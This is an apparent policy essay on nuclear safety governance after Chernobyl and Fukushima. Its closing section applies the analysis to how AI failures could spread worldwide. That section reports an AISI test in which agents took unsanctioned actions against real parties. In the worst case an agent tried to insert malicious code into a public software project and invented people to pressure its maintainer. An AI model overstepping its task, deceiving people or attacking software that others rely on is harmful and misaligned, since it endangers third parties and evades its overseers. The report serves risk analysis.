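States moved quickly after Chernobyl. After Three Mile Island, the IAEA's Board had settled for guidelines, issued in 1984 and 1985. IAEA staff now turned these into two draft conventions. Experts from 62 states began work on 21 July 1986 and finished in about a month, and the IAEA's General Conference adopted both conventions on 26 September. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all signed the notification convention that day. It needed the consent of only three states to enter into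 force. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs by signing, so it took effect on 27 October.

The Option Space attributes this speed largely to the IAEA, which had technical and legal staff and already had the Soviet Union as a member. Without the IAEA, governments would first have had to agree on who should call the meeting. That is plausible, but the drafts and the treaties' light requirements were just as important. Pelzer remarks that the more states take part in a negotiation, the vaguer the result tends to be.

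### What the notification convention requires

The duty to warn begins with Article 1 of the treaty, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). Three things must be true:

- The accident involves a listed facility or activity of a state that has joined, or of a company under its control. The list covers any reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites, transport and storage of fuel and waste, and radioactive sources in medicine, industry, farming and spacecraft.
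- Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
- The release has crossed or may cross a border and could be "of radiological safety significance for another State".

Article 2 then requires the state to notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, every country that is or may be physically affected. The state must give the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place. It must do this "forthwith", but the article sets no limit in hours, unlike the IAEA's 1960 safety rules, which set 48.

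The state must then "promptly" send the more detailed information listed in Article 5: the cause, the likely course of the accident, the quantity and make-up of the release, how high it rose, weather forecasts, radiation measurements and any protective measures outside the plant. A foreign official could use this to estimate when the cloud will arrive and what it will contain. The state has to supply only what it has at the time, but it must send updates. It may also mark information as confidential.

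The IAEA's main role is to relay information. Article 4 requires it to pass the first warning to its members, the convention's parties, any other country at risk and relevant international organisations. It must also give the details to any member or party that asks. Article 6 requires the state that had the accident to answer an affected party's further questions as far as is reasonably practicable. Article 7 requires every party to name an office that can send and receive warnings around the clock.

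Article 8 requires the IAEA to study whether a radiation monitoring system is feasible, and how to set one up, if asked by a country that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state outside the convention. No other part of the convention addresses how a country could learn of an accident without the cooperation of the state where it happened.

States do not have to report two kinds of accident. The first is an accident with no significance abroad, which would probably include one like Three Mile Island. Italy and Saudi Arabia objected to this exemption when they joined and wanted states to report every accident, according to their declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The second is an accident involving nuclear weapons or weapon tests, which Article 1 does not list. Under Article 3, states "may" report accidents outside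 that list, but they don't have to. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states promised to do so voluntarily. India joined because of that promise but called the treaty defective, since fallout from a weapon would harm a neighbour just as much.

Pelzer thinks the convention's worst weakness is its test of significance. He reads Article 1 as letting the state where the accident happened decide whether the release is significant for other countries. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union asserted that it had released nothing harmful to other countries. Pelzer concludes that if the convention had already been in force, the Soviet Union would probably have kept silent, and would have been within its rights.

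Pelzer may go too far in concluding that the accident state alone decides whether a release is significant enough to report. Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention does not say who decides, and it covers a release that "could be" significant for another state, a test the material over Sweden plainly met. A neighbour could argue that a state that stayed silent had broken the treaty, but it would have trouble getting a ruling. Article 11 lets a party take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if it remains unsettled after a year, but states can opt out of this when they join, and the Soviet Union, China, France, India and many others did. Pelzer is therefore close to right in practice, because the accident state decides first and may never have to defend its decision in court.

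The convention is still useful when a government is willing to warn others but needs to know whom to call and what to tell them. It also makes a government's silence harder to excuse. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations and all the large nuclear-power countries.

### Who helps, and who pays

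The second treaty signed that day covers help after an accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 131 parties to it, again including four organisations. Article 2 of the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) allows a state that needs help to ask any other party or the IAEA, wherever the accident began. It can ask for experts and equipment, or ask another country to treat its injured or take in people who have had to leave home.

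A state that is asked for help must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, and reply, but it does not have to help. The IAEA's draft would have obliged it to use its "best endeavours" within its capabilities. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the negotiators that this was a genuine obligation but one that "does not go very far", and they still removed it.

Nobody can force a country to accept help either. Under Article 3 the requesting state directs the work on its own territory, and under Article 11 it can end the help at any time. The helpers stay in charge of their own staff and equipment.

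A state that requests help must pay for it unless the helper offers it free. In deciding whether to charge, the helper must consider where the accident started, the needs of developing countries and the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities, but it may still charge. A country that suffers from a neighbour's accident and asks a third country for radiation specialists may therefore have to pay for them itself, and the convention gives it no way to recover the money from the neighbour.

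Helpers also get legal protection. The requesting state may not sue them for damage they cause while helping, and it must handle claims that others bring against them. It compensates them for injured staff and lost equipment, except for losses someone caused deliberately. States may opt out of much of this when they join. The rules make sense, since few governments would send engineers into a burning reactor if a mistake could bring them before a foreign court.

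Governments have since added practical arrangements that the two conventions lack. The IAEA runs an emergency centre that is open day and night, and the officials who would send or receive a warning meet every two years. According to the IAEA, its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the 2022 meeting that all the agency's help to Ukraine's nuclear plants during the war had gone through this framework. The IAEA also responds to emergencies that the treaties don't strictly cover.

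### Europe's faster trigger

In December 1987 the European Community adopted its own warning rule, which now binds all EU members. The rule's communications network, the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE), also includes some countries outside the EU, such as Switzerland.

A member state must alert the European Commission and the other members likely to be affected when it decides to protect its public in a radiological emergency with widespread measures such as an evacuation, an order to stay indoors or a ban on fresh milk. The emergency may be an accident on its own territory or abnormal radioactivity that it has detected and cannot explain. The state must say what it is doing and why, and send the information the others need to limit the harm. The other members must report the measures they have taken and the radiation they have measured in food, water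 and the environment.

This trigger is better than the one in the IAEA convention because it depends on a fact, such as whether a government has ordered an evacuation, rather than on an opinion about whether a release is significant for another country. If such a rule had bound the Soviet Union, it would have had to warn other countries when it evacuated Pripyat on 27 April, the day before Forsmark's alarm. Sweden would also have had to report its findings once it took protective measures of its own.

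A government could still keep an accident secret if it did not evacuate its people. European countries have partly addressed this problem with a separate system that shares readings from thousands of automatic monitoring stations. The stations would now quickly detect significant fallout over Europe, even if the government responsible did not admit to an accident.

### Why no state brought a claim

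No government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union for the damage. A liability treaty would have been the simplest route, but when the accident happened the Paris convention had only 14 parties and the Vienna convention nine. The Soviet Union had joined neither and had no nuclear liability law at home, so foreign victims could not hold a Soviet operator liable under special nuclear rules.

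That left the general law on harm between states. Within weeks, international lawyers were comparing Chernobyl with three earlier cases, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*. They saw crucial differences between Chernobyl and each case.

The best known case concerned a smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose sulphur fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941, and its ruling is usually cited for the principle that a state must not let its territory be used to harm another. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration. In the second case, British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and the International Court of Justice found Albania liable for failing to warn of them. This case is the closest to the Soviet Union's silence after Chernobyl, but it also depended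 on consent, because the court could hear it only once Albania had accepted its authority. In the third, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million, but a treaty on space objects already made the launching state liable without proof of fault.

No such treaty covered Chernobyl, and no court had power over the Soviet Union without its consent. It was also unclear whether a state is liable for any serious harm that crosses its border or only for harm it carelessly failed to prevent. The Soviet Union could have argued that foreign governments caused many of the losses themselves by setting needlessly strict food limits, and the gap between Norway's limits of 600 and 6,000 becquerels would have supported that argument.

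Politics probably mattered as much as law. Most of Western Europe's larger countries had reactors, so their governments had reason to hesitate before establishing that a state must pay for all the damage its fallout causes abroad. They also wanted Soviet engineers to come to Vienna in August and talk openly, which a lawsuit would not have encouraged. In a report on liability for pollution across borders, the Library of Congress doubted that the Soviet Union would ever reimburse a foreign state.

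Farmers therefore turned to their own governments for compensation, which taxpayers funded. West Germany's nuclear law already provided federal compensation for people in Germany who could not otherwise recover their losses from a foreign accident, and officials also made special payments to vegetable growers. Britain compensated sheep farmers, and Norway and Sweden compensated reindeer herders.

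The Soviet Union paid none of the foreign losses, so *f* in the home-share model was zero. The payments helped many of the victims but gave no government a reason to build a safer reactor.

### Liability after Chernobyl

Victims in a country that had joined the Paris liability convention generally had no claim under the Vienna convention, and vice versa, even though the two had much the same rules. In September 1988 states adopted a Joint Protocol to connect them. If two countries have joined different conventions but both have joined the protocol, victims in one can claim for an accident in the other as if their own country belonged to the other's convention. Only the convention that covers the plant applies to each accident, so courts do not have to choose between two sets of rules. The protocol would not have helped Chernobyl's victims, because it extends the conventions' reach only among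 states that have joined one of them.

A protocol to the Vienna convention, dated 12 September 1997, made larger changes. It raised the lowest limit a state may set on an operator's liability from $5 million, at its 1963 gold value, to 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $400 million. It gave victims thirty years instead of ten to claim for death and injury. It also extended cover to damage in countries that had not joined, though a state may exclude a non-member that has nuclear plants and offers nothing similar in return.

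States adopted a second agreement the same day, the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, which came into force only in 2015. It adds an international fund to what the operator and its government pay. The parties contribute mainly in proportion to their nuclear capacity, and half the fund is reserved for victims outside the country of the accident. The convention also widens the definition of damage to include the cost of restoring the environment, income lost because of environmental damage, and the cost of preventive measures. These categories would cover much of what European farmers and governments lost in 1986 better than the old ones did.

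Members of the Paris convention went further in 2004, agreeing to a minimum liability of €700 million, but the change did not take effect until 2022. Ukraine joined the Vienna convention in 1996 and Russia in 2005. Other large nuclear countries, including China, have not joined any of these treaties. The lawyers Johan Rautenbach, Wolfram Tonhauser and Anthony Wetherall observe in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume that other states have less reason to join when the leading nuclear states do not.

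Even where the treaties apply, the amounts are tiny compared with the damage from an accident like Chernobyl. In the earlier example of a reactor near a border, the safety upgrade wasn't worthwhile for the government unless it would owe foreigners just over $100 billion after an accident. The Vienna minimum of about $400 million is less than 0.5 per cent of that. Countries may set higher limits, and a few, such as Germany and Japan, don't cap liability at all. But the treaties make the operator liable rather than the state that licensed it, and an operator can't pay more than it owns. The treaties therefore make it easier for victims to collect some compensation, but they barely change what a government gains from preventing an accident.

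### What stayed with the reactor's own state

None of these agreements gave a state a say in how safe its neighbour's reactors must be. The notification convention applies once radioactive material has escaped or is about to, the assistance convention once a state asks for help, and the liability treaties once someone has been harmed. Even the European alert system, the strictest of them, lets each member decide what makes a reactor fit to run. Gorbachev had called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, but in 1986 governments settled for rules about the consequences of accidents. Some later took up the harder subject of reactor safety in the Convention on Nuclear Safety and through reviews among reactor operators.

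The Soviet Union restarted Chernobyl's Unit 1 in early October 1986, within days of signing the two conventions. The unit had the same basic design as the reactor that exploded, but Soviet engineers had modified it and Soviet officials judged the changes sufficient. Sweden, which had measured the fallout and compensated its herders, had no right to be consulted about the restart.

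## How far reactor safety moved beyond national control after Chernobyl

Governments did not negotiate a treaty on preventing reactor accidents until the 1990s. Germany took the initiative, according to the German environment ministry's (BMUV) page *Convention on Nuclear Safety*. More than 80 countries attended the Vienna conference that adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and the convention came into force in October 1996. Nearly every country with a power reactor has joined, but no member can use the convention to close another member's reactor.

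### What the convention asks of a state

In the preamble to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), the parties acknowledge that accidents can do harm across borders. They also reaffirm that responsibility for safety "rests with the State having jurisdiction over a nuclear installation", and the articles follow that principle.

Each party must set up a licensing system and a regulator with enough authority, money and staff to inspect plants and suspend licences. It must keep the regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, which many countries had not done before Chernobyl. Other articles cover training, quality control, design, operation and emergency plans. A party that plans a new plant must consult any neighbours an accident might affect and, if they ask, give them enough information to judge the risk for themselves. The neighbours may object but cannot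 veto the plant.

Most of these duties are promises to take "appropriate steps", without technical limits that an outsider could check. Article 6 comes closest to an order to close a reactor. It requires each party to review its existing reactors and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If that is not enough, the party should plan to shut the reactor down as soon as practically possible. But the state judges what is practicable, and it may consider its energy supply and the social and economic effects when timing the shutdown. A government that needed the electricity could run a bad reactor for years and still argue that it was complying. Nobody could take it to court under the convention, because Article 29 only requires parties that disagree to consult one another at a meeting.

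The convention applies only to land-based civil power plants and the fuel and waste stores on their sites. *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, noted that the draft convention would not have covered an accident in April 1993 at a reprocessing plant in a Russian military complex.

Member countries put pressure on each other through peer review. At least every three years, each country reports on how it meets each duty, and the others question it. For the meeting of April 2026, countries had to report by September 2025, send written questions by December and answer the ones they received by March. In Vienna they split into seven groups, each with a mix of large nuclear countries, small ones and countries without reactors. Each group discussed its countries' reports in confidence and agreed by consensus on a written review of each country. Since a country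 belongs to the group that reviews it, it can presumably block criticism it will not accept.

The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety records 98 members and 5,481 written questions, about 96 per cent of which were answered on time. The thirteen members that filed no report have no nuclear power plants. Thirty-three members asked no written questions. Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, is still not a member.

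### Who refused a stronger treaty

While governments were drafting the convention, the US auditors asked officials from 24 countries what it should contain. Eighteen of these countries ran 87 per cent of the world's nuclear plants. Officials from 21 countries, including the United States, opposed both binding technical standards and international enforcement, mainly because they saw safety as a national responsibility. The other three wanted both, and two of them also wanted compulsory inspections, possibly by the IAEA. These three countries had no nuclear power plants but their neighbours did, so they would have suffered from an accident next door without having to pay for any upgrades that a stricter treaty required.

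The United States argued that any standards countries could agree on would be weaker than many national rules. Officials from two of the three dissenting countries replied that Western plants already exceeded the proposed standards, and that the standards were meant to bring bad reactors up to a minimum. The officials seem to have been right on this point, because a minimum standard does not stop a country from requiring more.

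The argument about membership was harder to answer. The most worrying reactors were in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and their governments were unlikely to sign a treaty that they would immediately break. Stoiber (1994), in *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)*, a memo for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that some countries feared being "automatically in violation of the convention at the moment we sign". Peer review was the compromise that persuaded these governments to join.

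Stoiber also writes that no state was willing to accept a multilateral regulator. Either the three dissenters had given up by then or he left them out. The United States was determined to keep the IAEA's role small and planned to object even to letting the agency check national reports for completeness and consistency.

In March 1994, Senator Bob Graham introduced a resolution that would have strengthened the convention by supporting a ban on exports of nuclear power technology to countries that did not follow it. Stoiber commented that the convention was meant to help countries reach an acceptable level of safety, not necessarily to punish them for falling short. Governments thus left out the kind of bargain that had helped spread safeguards, in which a country accepted inspection to get reactors and fuel.

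### Reviewers from abroad

Since 1983, the IAEA had been sending teams to examine how nuclear plants were run, and demand for them grew after Chernobyl. An Operational Safety Review Team, or OSART, consists of experienced staff from other countries who spend up to three weeks at a plant. They watch people work, read the records and recommend changes. They come only if the government invites them, and the government decides what to do with their advice.

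A blunt review can still have an effect. In 1991 an IAEA team found the four oldest reactors at Kozloduy, in Bulgaria, in such poor condition that the agency urged the government not to run them without repairs. Bulgaria shut down two of them, repaired them with European money and help from foreign operators, and later restarted them.

The companies that run reactors have a separate system, which grew out of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities set up in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Besides sharing incident reports, INPO sends teams from other companies into each American plant about every two years and gives the plant a confidential grade. Chief executives hear the grades in front of one another, and the industry's own insurer considers them when setting premiums. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania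 after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and the chief executive soon left.

Companies accept this treatment because an accident at one plant can turn the public and the regulator against all of them. After Chernobyl, operators elsewhere saw that this was true worldwide. They met in Paris in 1987 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modeled on INPO, in Moscow in May 1989. Its members are operators rather than governments, so Soviet and American engineers could inspect each other's plants without a treaty. Every operator of a commercial power reactor now belongs to WANO.

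The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) copied the reviews of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but it lacks the pressures that make American companies act on them, because no world regulator backs it and its members have no common insurer. It gives its findings to the operator in confidence, so the public cannot tell whether the operator followed the advice. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, members agreed to have every plant reviewed at least once every four years instead of every six. More frequent reviews make neglect harder to hide from other operators, but WANO still cannot shut down a reactor.

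### Paying Ukraine to close Chernobyl

The Soviet Union restarted the three reactors at Chernobyl that survived the accident. A fire permanently shut down Unit 2 in 1991. Ukraine's parliament had voted to close the whole plant, but it reversed that decision in 1993 because the newly independent country was short of energy and money.

Western governments could not order Ukraine to close the Chernobyl plant, so they negotiated its closure. In December 1995 the G7 group of large industrial democracies and the European Commission signed a memorandum with Ukraine, which agreed to close the plant by 2000. They offered about $2.3 billion in return, mostly as loans, for energy projects, safety and closure costs. Unit 1 shut in November 1996, and Unit 3, the last reactor still operating, shut on 15 December 2000.

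The memorandum was not a binding treaty, and Ukraine kept bargaining until the plant closed. Its president, Leonid Kuchma, repeatedly linked the closure to money for finishing two newer reactors elsewhere in the country. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved a loan for them the month Unit 3 shut. Ukraine later rejected the terms and finished the reactors mostly with its own money.

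In the home-share model, this kind of deal lowers *c*, the cost of the precaution to the government taking it. In the earlier border example, the government would have agreed to the $1 billion upgrade if foreigners had paid more than half the bill. They would have had good reason to pay, since the upgrade would have saved them $1.5 billion. Payments can therefore work where law does not, but a country may learn to keep a dangerous reactor running until someone pays it to stop.

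The work at Chernobyl was part of a larger effort to improve safety at Soviet-designed reactors. The United States and 20 other countries and international organisations contributed $1.9 billion to this effort, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010). The money paid for equipment and for training regulators. Little of this depended on the convention, which has no fund for improving reactors.

### The price of joining the European Union

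The European Union (EU) could offer countries membership as well as money. In the late 1990s it told three applicants that they would have to close reactors it considered too expensive to bring up to Western standards.

| Country | Reactors | Closed | Joined the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Ignalina 1 and 2 | End of 2004 and end of 2009 | May 2004 |
| Slovakia | Two older reactors at Bohunice | End of 2006 and end of 2008 | May 2004 |
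| Bulgaria | Kozloduy 1 and 2; Kozloduy 3 and 4 | End of 2002; end of 2006 | January 2007 |

Lithuania gave up the most. Its Ignalina plant used the same basic design as Chernobyl and supplied about 70 per cent of the country's electricity in its last year. In a referendum in October 2008, nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep the second reactor running, but turnout was slightly too low for the result to count. The government closed the reactor on time. By April 2026 Lithuania could report for the first time as a country without an operating nuclear installation, according to *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a notice from its regulator, VATESI.

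Slovakia tested the promise in January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off its gas. The government announced that it would restart the Bohunice reactor it had closed days earlier. The European Commission warned that this would break Slovakia's EU accession treaty, and Slovakia never restarted the reactor. The EU could no longer withhold membership, but by then the promise was part of EU law, which the Commission could enforce in court.

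The EU also helped pay for the three closure programmes. The European Court of Auditors later put the EU's support at €3.8 billion up to 2020. Without this money, governments would have found the closures much harder to defend at home.

But the closures are poor evidence that foreigners judge safety better than national regulators do. Bulgaria had spent heavily on Kozloduy 3 and 4, and an IAEA team reported in 2002 that they had become comparable in safety to plants of similar age elsewhere. The EU still insisted on closing them. Britain, already a member, kept running old gas-cooled reactors that lacked the kind of containment building modern plants have. The EU could make closure a condition of joining, but it had no comparable leverage over existing members.

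### Safety rules that a court can enforce

EU members later made binding rules through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, a separate treaty organisation with the same members. Euratom had set radiation limits since the 1950s, but governments disputed whether it had any authority over reactor safety. The dispute reached the European Court of Justice because Euratom wanted to join the Convention on Nuclear Safety and had to declare which articles fell within its powers. In December 2002 the court ruled that Euratom had more authority over reactor safety than governments had admitted.

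The Commission proposed binding safety rules within weeks. Countries including Britain, Germany, Finland and Sweden opposed them, and the proposal stalled. In June 2009, members adopted a milder directive that obliges each country to have an independent regulator and to invite an international review of its regulatory system at least every ten years. According to GAO's 2010 report, members based the directive partly on the convention and on IAEA safety documents. They had therefore already accepted much of the directive's content, but the Commission could now take a country to court for ignoring it.

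In July 2014, after Fukushima, members strengthened the directive with an amendment that sets a safety objective for every plant. The objective is to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid both early releases of radioactive material that leave no time for emergency measures and large releases that require long-lasting measures. New reactors must meet this objective, and regulators use it to judge which improvements to older reactors are reasonably practicable. Every six years, members also examine one technical subject together and review each other's results, beginning with the ageing of reactors in 2017.

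The EU has moved reactor safety further beyond national control than any other group of countries. But national regulators still issue the licences, and no EU body can shut a reactor. Euratom's safety directives also bind only its members, so they no longer apply to Britain, which left in 2020.

### Fukushima and the Swiss amendment

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off the power that cooled its reactors. Three cores melted. Japan had been a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) from the start, and its 2010 report assured the other parties that it "has ensured implementation of the CNS". But its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Hibbs (2015) concludes in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* that Japan did not uphold the articles on independent regulation and safe siting. An IAEA team had reviewed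 the regulator in 2007, but the review did not force any change in its position inside the ministry.

Soon after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA reviews and safety standards compulsory. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, suggested that the agency review one in ten of the world's reactors over three years, choosing them at random. Hibbs reports that China, India and the United States rejected compulsory measures as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In September 2011, IAEA members endorsed the Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, which relies on voluntary reviews. The plan calls for countries with nuclear power plants to host an IAEA review of operational safety, known as an OSART mission, within three years, and to host regular reviews of their regulators.

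Russia's position had changed considerably since 1986. Its support for stricter rules may have been sincere, but Russia was also a leading exporter of new reactors, and the rules would have hurt some competitors more than others.

In December 2013 Switzerland tried a narrower approach, proposing to add a safety objective to Article 18 of the convention, which covers design and construction. Plants would have to be built to prevent accidents and, if one occurred, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The same objective would guide improvements at existing plants. According to Hibbs, countries with older reactors, above all the United States, objected to this last part, arguing that the necessary changes would be so expensive or impractical that some plants would have to close.

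Part of the disagreement was about engineering. European governments had long made owners rebuild their plants to newer standards, and regulated electricity markets had let the owners recover the cost. American companies sold power in more competitive markets, and their regulator preferred cheaper measures that it considered effective, such as portable pumps and generators. Manufacturers also wanted to be sure that the new text would not favour a rival method of containing a molten core. Some designs hold the core inside the reactor vessel, while others catch it in a structure underneath.

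Diplomats and regulators from about 72 countries met in Vienna in February 2015 to decide on a proposed amendment to the convention, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*. The amendment needed two thirds of the votes and then approval by three quarters of the parties. Hibbs writes that opponents had already made sure it would fail. The conference instead adopted the non-binding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which states nearly the same objective for new plants as the amendment and asks countries to make reasonably practicable improvements to old ones in good time.

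By then EU members had put a very similar objective into their own directive, so supporting the Swiss amendment would add little to their obligations. The United States would have taken on a new legal duty and received nothing in return. Both sides had the same accident to learn from and discussed almost the same wording, but it became enforceable law only in the EU, which already had a common court.

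The convention has changed little since. In April 2026 the member countries recalled their commitment to the Vienna Declaration and noted that their national reports confirmed it, but each country had written its own report. They agreed only to procedural changes. They will survey members on how well the review process works, edit its guidelines, and consider how to discuss which new reactor types the convention should cover. They next meet in April 2029.

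### IAEA staff at Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in the first weeks of their 2022 invasion. An IAEA team set out for the plant that August, after months of negotiations described in World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission heads for Zaporizhzhia*. IAEA experts have been there ever since, and the agency now also keeps teams at Ukraine's other nuclear power plants. International staff had never stayed so long at a reactor to keep it safe.

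The IAEA's experts are at the Zaporizhzhia plant because both Ukraine and Russia allow it. Ukraine is the plant's lawful regulator and wants the agency there, while Russia controls the site. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, as saying that the mission "meets our interests" and that Russia had invited the experts to stay. Karpenko (2026), in *На ЗАЭС прошла очередная ротация экспертов МАГАТЭ*, reported for Russian state television that four specialists took over as the 37th team in November 2026 and that Russian soldiers and police guarded the changeover.

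The need for consent also limits what the IAEA team can see. After an attack near an electrical switchyard in February 2026, the team asked to inspect the plant's own switchyard for damage. Security restrictions had kept the agency's staff out of that area for several years, according to an IAEA update on ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service. In September 2024 the IAEA's General Conference had called on Russia to give the staff unrestricted and timely access, but it had no means of making Russia comply.

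The IAEA has been more useful as a go-between. Zaporizhzhia's reactors are shut down but still need electricity for cooling. On 25 November 2026 the plant lost its only remaining outside power line, the 28th such loss of the war, and fell back on diesel generators. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that staff turned off the heating and most of the cooling pumps to save fuel. Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) reports that a local ceasefire negotiated by the IAEA, its ninth at the plant, took effect on 5 December and that repair crews restored the connection. The agency has no authority over either army, but this ceasefire probably did more for reactor safety than most peer reviews do.

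The convention makes each state responsible for its own reactors and assumes that the state can reach them. The occupation has also shown that this assumption can fail. At the April 2026 meeting, Ukraine said that it could only partly meet its duties because it had lost control of the plant. Russia tried to report on Zaporizhzhia as if it were its own. The UK government rejected this in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), saying that only Ukraine may report on a Ukrainian plant. The parties recorded their disagreement in the meeting's papers but could not change who ran the reactors.

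### Did peer review make reactors safer?

Most people who take part in peer review think it works. For its 2010 report, GAO surveyed the 64 countries and organisations then bound by the convention. The 32 that replied operated 404 of the world's 437 power reactors, and nearly all of them found the convention very or somewhat useful for safety, both at home and worldwide. Chinese and Pakistani officials told GAO that it had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent and effective, though nobody forced them to.

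But these are officials' opinions of a process they help run. Half of those who replied also said the lack of performance measures made the convention less useful, since without them nobody can systematically track a country's progress. Hibbs thinks the convention may have raised standards but says its success "can't really be quantified".

According to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the rate of unplanned automatic reactor shutdowns fell by more than half between 1990 and the mid-2000s. Peer review probably contributed, because engineers could copy what worked at better plants. But equipment also improved in those years, some of the worst reactors closed, and owners had a strong commercial reason to avoid interruptions. Fewer sudden shutdowns also do not prove that a plant can survive a rare disaster. Fukushima's owner belonged to WANO, yet its reactors had no adequate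 defence against a large tsunami.

Confidentiality makes the evidence harder to judge. About two thirds of the countries in GAO's survey did not want the public to observe review meetings, and some officials said that privacy had made their national reports more thorough. This is plausible, since regulators will admit more to colleagues than to the press. But privacy also lets a government ignore criticism without its citizens finding out. The parties have since become somewhat more open, and the IAEA now publishes each national report 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects.

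Peer review has probably prevented some accidents by spreading good practice among people who wanted to learn. It works much less well when a government or company does not want to hear bad news, as in Japan. It also gives governments no new reason to pay for other people's safety.

National control over reactor safety therefore weakened after Chernobyl but did not end. Governments almost everywhere let foreigners examine and criticise their reactors, but let them make decisions only where the countries already shared law, as in the EU, or where the government wanted something in return, such as money for Ukraine or EU membership for Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria. The United States, China and India were in neither position, and they gave up no power over their reactors after either accident.

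## How an AI failure could spread worldwide and resist reversal

Wind carried Chernobyl's fallout across Europe, but once the releases ended, the amount of radioactive material could only shrink. Less than a thousandth of the iodine-131 was left after 80 days. The caesium-137 will last for generations, but it thins out with distance and does not multiply. Software, by contrast, can be copied without loss, so the same model can run in Stockholm and São Paulo at once and work equally well in both. However, people can switch software off, whereas nobody could stop the radioactive cloud once it was over Sweden.

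A local AI failure could become global through a flawed model that many countries use, through AI agents that act on foreign computers, or through copies of a model's weights. Failures could also pass from one agent to another, or a system could gain lasting control of money, computers or other resources. These routes can combine, but each requires different things to go wrong.

### The same model in many countries

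Companies and governments worldwide build services on the most capable models, which a few developers supply. For a flaw in one model to cause a global accident, the developer's tests must first miss it. Organisations in many countries must then rely on the model for something important, such as processing payments, and have no good substitute. The flaw must appear in many places at about the same time, or stay hidden until it has done damage in most of them. Finally, the harm must become serious before anyone can repair the flaw.

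In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats this ordinary software failure as a precedent for AI, because unconnected organisations failed together when their common supplier did. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations, but technicians restored most of the computers within about a week.

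CrowdStrike's fault was easy to notice because the computers crashed. If a model wrote software with a subtle weakness, the damage could be harder to notice. Attackers who broke into the software company SolarWinds kept their access for about fourteen months, and the company's updates carried their code to roughly 18,000 organisations.

Developers can reduce the danger by releasing a model in stages and keeping the previous version ready. Customers can use more than one supplier and make sure staff can still do the work by hand. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can also withdraw it everywhere at once. But withdrawal does more harm as more people depend on the model, and switching off one that thousands of hospitals use would itself cause international disruption.

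This route is the most plausible because it doesn't require the model to have aims of its own or people to lose the ability to shut it down. For the same reasons, people could probably recover from most failures of this kind.

### Agents that act on other people's computers

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. With internet access, it can reach a computer abroad as easily as one nearby. An accident starts when the agent goes beyond its task. It damages a foreign system only if that system's defences fail and the people running the agent don't notice in time. The damage spreads further only if many others depend on that system, as they do on some widely used software.

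In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw the beginning of such a sequence while testing how well seven AI models could break into simulated computer networks. It had given the models internet access to download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts them in nine of the model's 43 runs. The other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

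In the worst case, an agent went beyond its task and tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

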